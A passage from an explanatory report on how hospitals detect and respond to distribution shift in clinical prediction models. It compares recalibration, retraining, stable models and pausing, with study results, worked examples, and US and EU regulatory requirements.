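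Some training methods deliberately make the inputs from two populations look alike, which can hide the information that explains why their outcomes differ. Cai and colleagues studied a neural network that classifies land use from satellite images, trained so that its internal description of an image did not indicate whether the image was old or new. This training reduced the loss that DISDE assigned to inputs, but the conditional part grew, and the network was no more accurate on new images than an ordinary one.

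Even with suitable inputs and good overlap, a decomposition needs enough new outcomes. Suppose the hospital in the fever example knows last year's error rates exactly and has outcomes for 250 patients this year, as many as the eICU study had from the South. The inputs-first estimate of conditional shift's contribution is 7.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 12, so conditional shift could account for anywhere from a quarter of the 12-point rise to all of it. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 5,300 patients, even with a single yes-or-no input.

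## Choosing a response

Because the intervals are this wide, a hospital often has to choose a remedy before it knows which kind of shift has occurred. The table shows what each remedy requires and how it can fail.

| Response | When it fits | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight old records and refit | Covariate shift with good overlap | Old records with outcomes, new inputs | Repeats outdated risks if similar patients now have different outcomes |
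| Correct for prevalence | Label shift | New outcome rate, or an estimate from the number of alerts | Gives wrong risks if the disease now looks different |
| Recalibrate | Predictions too high or too low, but patients still in the right order | Hundreds to thousands of recent outcomes | Cannot repair the order, and may harm groups whose risk has not changed |
| Retrain | Risk has changed unevenly across patients | Usually thousands of recent outcomes | Overfits to few patients, or learns from outcomes the model has influenced |
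| Add an input | An unrecorded factor explains the change | Records of that factor, with outcomes | Does nothing if the factor is the wrong one |
| Pause | New disease or faulty data, and no current outcomes | Another way to find patients at risk | Patients lose any benefit the model still had |

Reweighting and prevalence correction can work without new outcome data, but choosing them for that reason can be a mistake. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a sepsis model performs badly at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Reweighting hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient.

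If the second hospital's monitor shows every pulse 10 beats too high, a reading of 110 there means what 100 meant at the first hospital. Reweighting would give extra weight to patients from the first hospital whose pulse really was 110, and who were sicker. Subtracting 10 from each reading would correct the error without any outcome data. Checking how a hospital records its inputs should therefore come before any statistical correction, as the readmission study with the miscounted emergency visits also found.

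### Recalibrating the old model

Recalibration uses the same line that tests calibration, with intercept a and slope b on the log-odds scale, and replaces each prediction with the corresponding value on the line. If a is −0.7 and b is 0.8, a predicted risk of 40% becomes 26%, and one of 5% becomes 4.5%. Patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

A hospital can also keep b at 1 and estimate only the intercept, which takes less data. At an average risk of 10%, a hospital can estimate the correction to the odds only to within a factor of about two from 100 patients' outcomes, and to within about 16% from 2,000. A correction based on the first 100 patients of a new wave could therefore make the predictions worse.

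*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found only 15 studies that had tried to keep clinical models accurate as data changed over time. All 11 studies that examined calibration found that it had deteriorated. Only three of the 12 that examined how well models ranked patients found a decline, and all three used data from the same Boston hospital. Recalibration reliably restored calibration but often did not improve the ranking. Refitting the model also improved calibration, but often no more than recalibration did.

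The review describes a procedure by Davis and colleagues for choosing between these options. It uses data from recent patients to compare leaving the model unchanged, recalibrating it and refitting it, then picks the simplest option that performs about as well as the more complicated ones. The procedure selected more complicated updates when calibration was worse and when more recent data were available. With few patients, almost any two options are statistically indistinguishable, so a result of no update may only mean that the hospital has too little data.

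### Survival models that update themselves

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested automatic updating on COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health in New York. The researchers trained models to predict 28-day survival, using 7,346 patients admitted to 11 hospitals before 23 April 2020. They then applied the models to 25,677 patients admitted to 12 hospitals over the next two years. Survival rose from 77.0% in the early period to 89.1% in the later one.

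After every 500 patients, the software calculated the Integrated Calibration Index, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, for the latest 2,000 patients. If the index exceeded 0.03, the software updated the model. It waited for each patient's 28 days to pass, so it used only outcomes that a hospital would have known by then. The table gives the results for one of the three model types. The other two gave similar results.

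| Update | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| Refitting with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.749 |
| Refitting with newly selected inputs | 0.019 | 0.758 |

Changing only the intercept removed more than four fifths of the calibration error. Most of the error must therefore have been in the same direction for most patients, as expected when survival improves generally. The AUROC showed almost no sign of a problem, but over a wide range of thresholds the original models would have led to worse decisions than treating all patients alike. The updated models generally had a positive net benefit.

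The small falls in AUROC after recalibration may be due to how the researchers pooled predictions from successive versions of the model. Recalibration does not change how a single version ranks patients, but a patient's place in the pooled ranking depends partly on which version produced the score. Pooling may also make calibration look better than it was, because overestimates in one wave can cancel underestimates in another.

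Some of the error was also present before any change over time. At a twelfth hospital that the researchers had left out of training, the index was already 0.047 in the first wave, high enough to trigger an update. The method therefore corrected for differences between hospitals as well as for later changes.

A smaller hospital would struggle to copy the method. Northwell needed about eight weeks, on average, to admit 2,000 COVID-19 patients, plus four weeks of follow-up. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need a year and a half to admit that many, which is longer than most variants lasted.

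### How often to retrain

Simulations tested retraining in three situations, using models that predicted sepsis 24 hours ahead. The data came from 112,972 stays at four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022. In each simulation, the researchers trained a model on the earlier stays, then added later stays in batches and retrained it after each batch. They tested both the original and the retrained model on the next batch. The table gives the final AUROCs for models made of many small decision trees.

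| Situation | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, from July 2020 | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| Same sepsis definition, from January 2021 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| New sepsis definition, with all old records relabelled | 0.852 | 0.877 |

In the pandemic simulation, the retrained model used more than twice as many stays as the original, so it might have improved only because it had more data. But the researchers also tried dropping the oldest stays as they added new ones, and this made no notable difference. That suggests the gain came from including recent patients in the training data.

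The second situation was meant to represent covariate shift, but it was only a later period in which the definition of sepsis stayed the same. Sepsis had become more common, and nobody checked whether patients with similar inputs still had the same risk. The period also fell within the pandemic.

In the third situation, the researchers created a conditional shift by training the original model on an older definition, Sepsis-1, and testing it on Sepsis-3. Its AUROC was 0.852, almost the same as the 0.853 of the model trained on Sepsis-3 from the start. Retraining on the old Sepsis-1 records combined with new Sepsis-3 records produced a model that, for most of the simulation, was worse than the one that was never retrained. Relabelling the old records solved the problem, but a hospital can do this only if it still has the data that the new definition requires.

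The researchers concluded that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, would probably be enough. The simulations provide little support for a particular schedule, because they used only one batch size for each situation (6,000 stays for the pandemic and 4,000 for the others). Comparing schedules properly would require retraining the same model weekly, every two months and yearly on the same patients. Results were mixed for neural networks, in which the researchers retrained only the final layers.

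Other evidence on timing is also inconclusive. The Linz researchers recommended frequent retraining, but in Munich, giving more weight to recent pre-pandemic data did not help. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that updating after an alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals.

### Adapting without new outcomes

A model that relied only on relationships that stay the same over time would need less updating. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested five methods meant to produce such models, using intensive care records from Boston between 2008 and 2019. Some methods look for patterns that hold in every training period. Others make the network represent patients similarly across periods, and can use data from new patients whose outcomes are unknown. The models predicted death, a long stay, ventilation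 and sepsis from data available four hours after admission.

Sepsis prediction deteriorated most. In 2017 to 2019, a model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 had an AUROC 0.090 lower than one trained on patients from that later period. Ordinary training on all records up to 2016 recovered part of the loss. The special methods, trained on the same years, did better than ordinary training in some comparisons and worse in others, but never by more than 0.05.

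Guo and colleagues expressed this as results for 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis. The oldest model would miss five cases and raise 32 false alarms. A model trained in the ordinary way on data up to 2016 would miss three cases and raise 29 false alarms. A method that also used data from 1,500 new patients, without their outcomes, would miss three cases and raise 28 false alarms. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from more recent training data.

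One reason for the failure is that making old and new patients look alike can remove a real difference between them. Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to cough recordings in *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*. One such difference appears in Coswara, one of their two crowdsourced collections, where 12% of the earlier recordings came from people with COVID-19, compared with 80% of the later ones.

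If the network's descriptions of the two groups became identical, the model would flag the same share of each. A model that classified the earlier recordings perfectly would flag 12% of them, and therefore 12% of the later ones. But 80% of the later recordings came from infected people, so its sensitivity there could be no higher than 15%. In practice, training makes the groups only partly alike, but the problem gets worse as they become more alike.

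The cough system uses MMD, the measure described earlier, to compare the network's descriptions of new and old recordings, and a cumulative-sum chart raises an alarm when the difference grows. After an alarm, the system either makes the two groups look alike or requests the infection status of people whose predictions are uncertain and retrains on those cases, which Ganitidis and colleagues call active learning. The system was developed on the earlier part of each collection and tested on the later part.

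| | COVID-19 Sounds | Coswara |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier recordings (share infected) | 1,040 (43%) | 1,395 (12%) |
| Later recordings (share infected) | 421 (64%) | 601 (80%) |
| AUROC before and after the split | 0.69, then 0.61 | 0.67, then 0.60 |
| Largest reported gain from active learning | 30% | 60% |

The gains are measured in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Making the groups look alike consistently helped with COVID-19 Sounds but had mixed effects with Coswara, which fits the argument above. Active learning generally helped more. On COVID-19 Sounds, it beat choosing recordings at random in 36 of 40 batches.

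The largest gains are weak evidence of typical performance. For Coswara, a batch could contain as few as 20 recordings, of which only about four would be from uninfected people at the later infection rate. Correctly classifying one more of those four raises balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Participants also reported their own infection status, so some of the new labels may have been wrong. The experiment suggests that a few well-chosen outcomes are more useful than many recordings without outcomes, but it does not show that the system would work in a clinic.

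Later work on hospital records has had more success by first training on far more patients. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a network at Stanford to predict the next day's medical codes from a patient's history. They then fed the network's representation of each patient into simple models of four hospital outcomes. The training data came from 2009 to 2012, and the test data extended to 2021.

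Prediction deteriorated most for long stays and admission to intensive care. For these outcomes, the AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years with this approach, compared with 7% for ordinary models. For readmission within 30 days, it fell more with this approach (7.3%) than with the ordinary model (4.4%). Effects on calibration were mixed. The network was also trained on many patients who were not in the ordinary models' training data, so its advantage may come from more data as much as from more stable relationships.

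*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a narrower method for handling the US change of diagnosis codes in October 2015. Its model aligns the old and new codes directly. In one test, the model ranked patients only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.62. Removing either of its two alignment steps lowered the AUROC to between 0.60 and 0.61, so the gain from each step was small.

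### Leaving out unstable inputs

Developers can also decide in advance which relationships are likely to change and build a model that does not depend on them. Subbaswamy and Saria argued for such "shift-stable" models in *From Development to Deployment* (2020). Waiting for a model to fail exposes patients to its errors, and the hospital may not have enough outcome data to correct it quickly. A causal graph can show which inputs depend on local policy before anyone has seen data from the next hospital.

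Butler and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model that predicts severe dementia within two years. Its inputs are a blood marker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe the drug only when symptoms are advanced, while others start early, so a prescription is a sign of advanced symptoms only at the first kind of clinic.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of leaving out the drug. Two clinics each have 100 patients with the blood marker. In each clinic, 36 of these patients will develop severe dementia, and for simplicity the drug does not affect whether they do.

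| | Late-prescribing clinic | Early-prescribing clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe dementia among patients on the drug | 30 of 40 | 34 of 80 |
| Severe dementia among the others | 6 of 60 | 2 of 20 |
| Cases predicted by the first clinic's model, with the drug as an input | 36 | 62 |
| AUROC with the drug as an input | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Cases predicted without the drug as an input | 36 | 36 |
| AUROC without the drug as an input | 0.50 | 0.50 |

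The model that omits the drug predicts the right number of cases at both clinics but does not distinguish between these patients. The model that includes it greatly overestimates risk at the second clinic but still ranks patients better there. A clinic that could collect new outcomes would do better to keep the drug as an input and retrain the model, while one that could not, and that needed accurate risk estimates, might prefer to leave the drug out.

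Butler and colleagues acknowledge that unstable relationships can still be useful, and say that stable ones provide a lower bound on performance after deployment. That bound depends on the causal graph being right. If the second clinic also used a different test for the blood marker, and the graph had no arrow for that difference, the supposedly stable model would fail too. Butler and colleagues say that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in staffing, policy or professional habits may be hard to represent in them.

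The case for stable models is strongest when developers can name a specific unstable input, such as a surgeon's pen mark on a skin photograph. It is weaker when a model uses hundreds of inputs from hospital records. In 2019, nobody could have added an arrow for COVID-19 to a causal diagram, although a developer could have foreseen that clinicians might change how they order tests.

### What an update can damage

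An update can harm patients for whom the old model was right. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 500 vaccinated and 500 unvaccinated patients. Vaccination has lowered the true risk to 10% for the vaccinated patients, but it is still 20% for the others. The average risk is now 15%, so recalibration lowers everyone's prediction to 15%. Overall calibration looks perfect, but the model now underestimates the risk for unvaccinated patients. If the alert threshold is 18%, the model also stops triggering alerts for them.

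Adding vaccination as an input would solve this if the hospital records it. If it doesn't, the hospital should compare the old and new versions in each important group before switching. In the Northwell study, calibration after updating differed little by sex, race or virus variant, but this may not hold for smaller groups.

A model can also affect the outcomes that a hospital later uses to retrain it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model's alarm also goes off for 100 patients without it. If doctors record sepsis in 30 of these false alarms, the records contain 130 cases. A model retrained on these records learns that patients who resemble the earlier false alarms often have sepsis. It then raises more such alarms, and doctors record some of those as sepsis too.

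In simulations by Adam and colleagues, described in a 2021 review by Guo and colleagues, refitting on all past data protected better against this feedback than refitting on recent data alone. Records from before the model's introduction are free of its influence but are the most likely to be out of date, so a hospital that expects both feedback and a real change in risk has no ideal training period. Running the new version for a while with its scores hidden from staff would provide recent outcomes that its own alerts had not affected.

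### When to pause

Pausing is the right response when continuing to use the model is expected to do more harm than good, and a hospital can estimate this roughly without a new model. In the earlier fever example, the arrival of COVID-19 reduced the share of correct alerts from 20% to 12.5%. A hospital willing to accept nine needless checks for each useful one needs at least 10% of alerts to be correct, so it would keep the alarm on.

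If a staff shortage made each check twice as burdensome, the hospital would accept only 4.5 needless checks for each useful one. At least 18% of alerts would then have to be correct, so the same alarm would no longer be worthwhile. Whether to pause the alarm therefore depends on conditions on the wards as well as on the model, as it did at Michigan.

The hospital would not know the 12.5% figure. If it reviewed 100 alerts, it might find 12 correct ones, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 20%, which includes both thresholds. Reviewing more alerts would narrow the interval. Meanwhile, the hospital could raise the alarm threshold or silence alerts only for patients with a positive COVID-19 test, who are missing from the old data.

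### Who decides

A hospital can turn off an alert or change its threshold at once, but if the model is proprietary, usually only the vendor can add an input or change how the model processes laboratory results. The hospital has the outcome data and knows when its testing or treatment has changed. Contracts therefore need to specify who checks calibration, who pays for an update and how quickly the vendor must respond.

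*An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* assigns data scientists to check whether the population has changed and to consider retraining. Someone also needs the authority to act on their findings, which at Michigan belonged to a clinical AI committee. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* lists a mechanism for suspending use among the requirements for responsible deployment.

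Regulators mainly supervise manufacturers. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes the software in a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

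Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for updating a model should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan could allow yearly recalibration if each new version passed a specified test. Such a plan would be less useful in a pandemic, because a manufacturer writing one in 2019 would almost certainly not have proposed adding a COVID-19 test as an input.

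Such a plan covers changes to a model but does not ensure that anyone notices when a change is needed. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duties. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which leaves monitoring largely to hospitals and vendors.

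The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices throughout their use. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must also update a safety report at least once a year. An annual report would come too late for a change as sudden as that of spring 2020, so the manufacturer's continuous monitoring matters more.

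The EU's AI Act adds a monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems and requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them and inform the provider of risks. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Like the American plans, the Act lets a provider specify future changes in the first assessment and make them later without a new assessment. Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later training.
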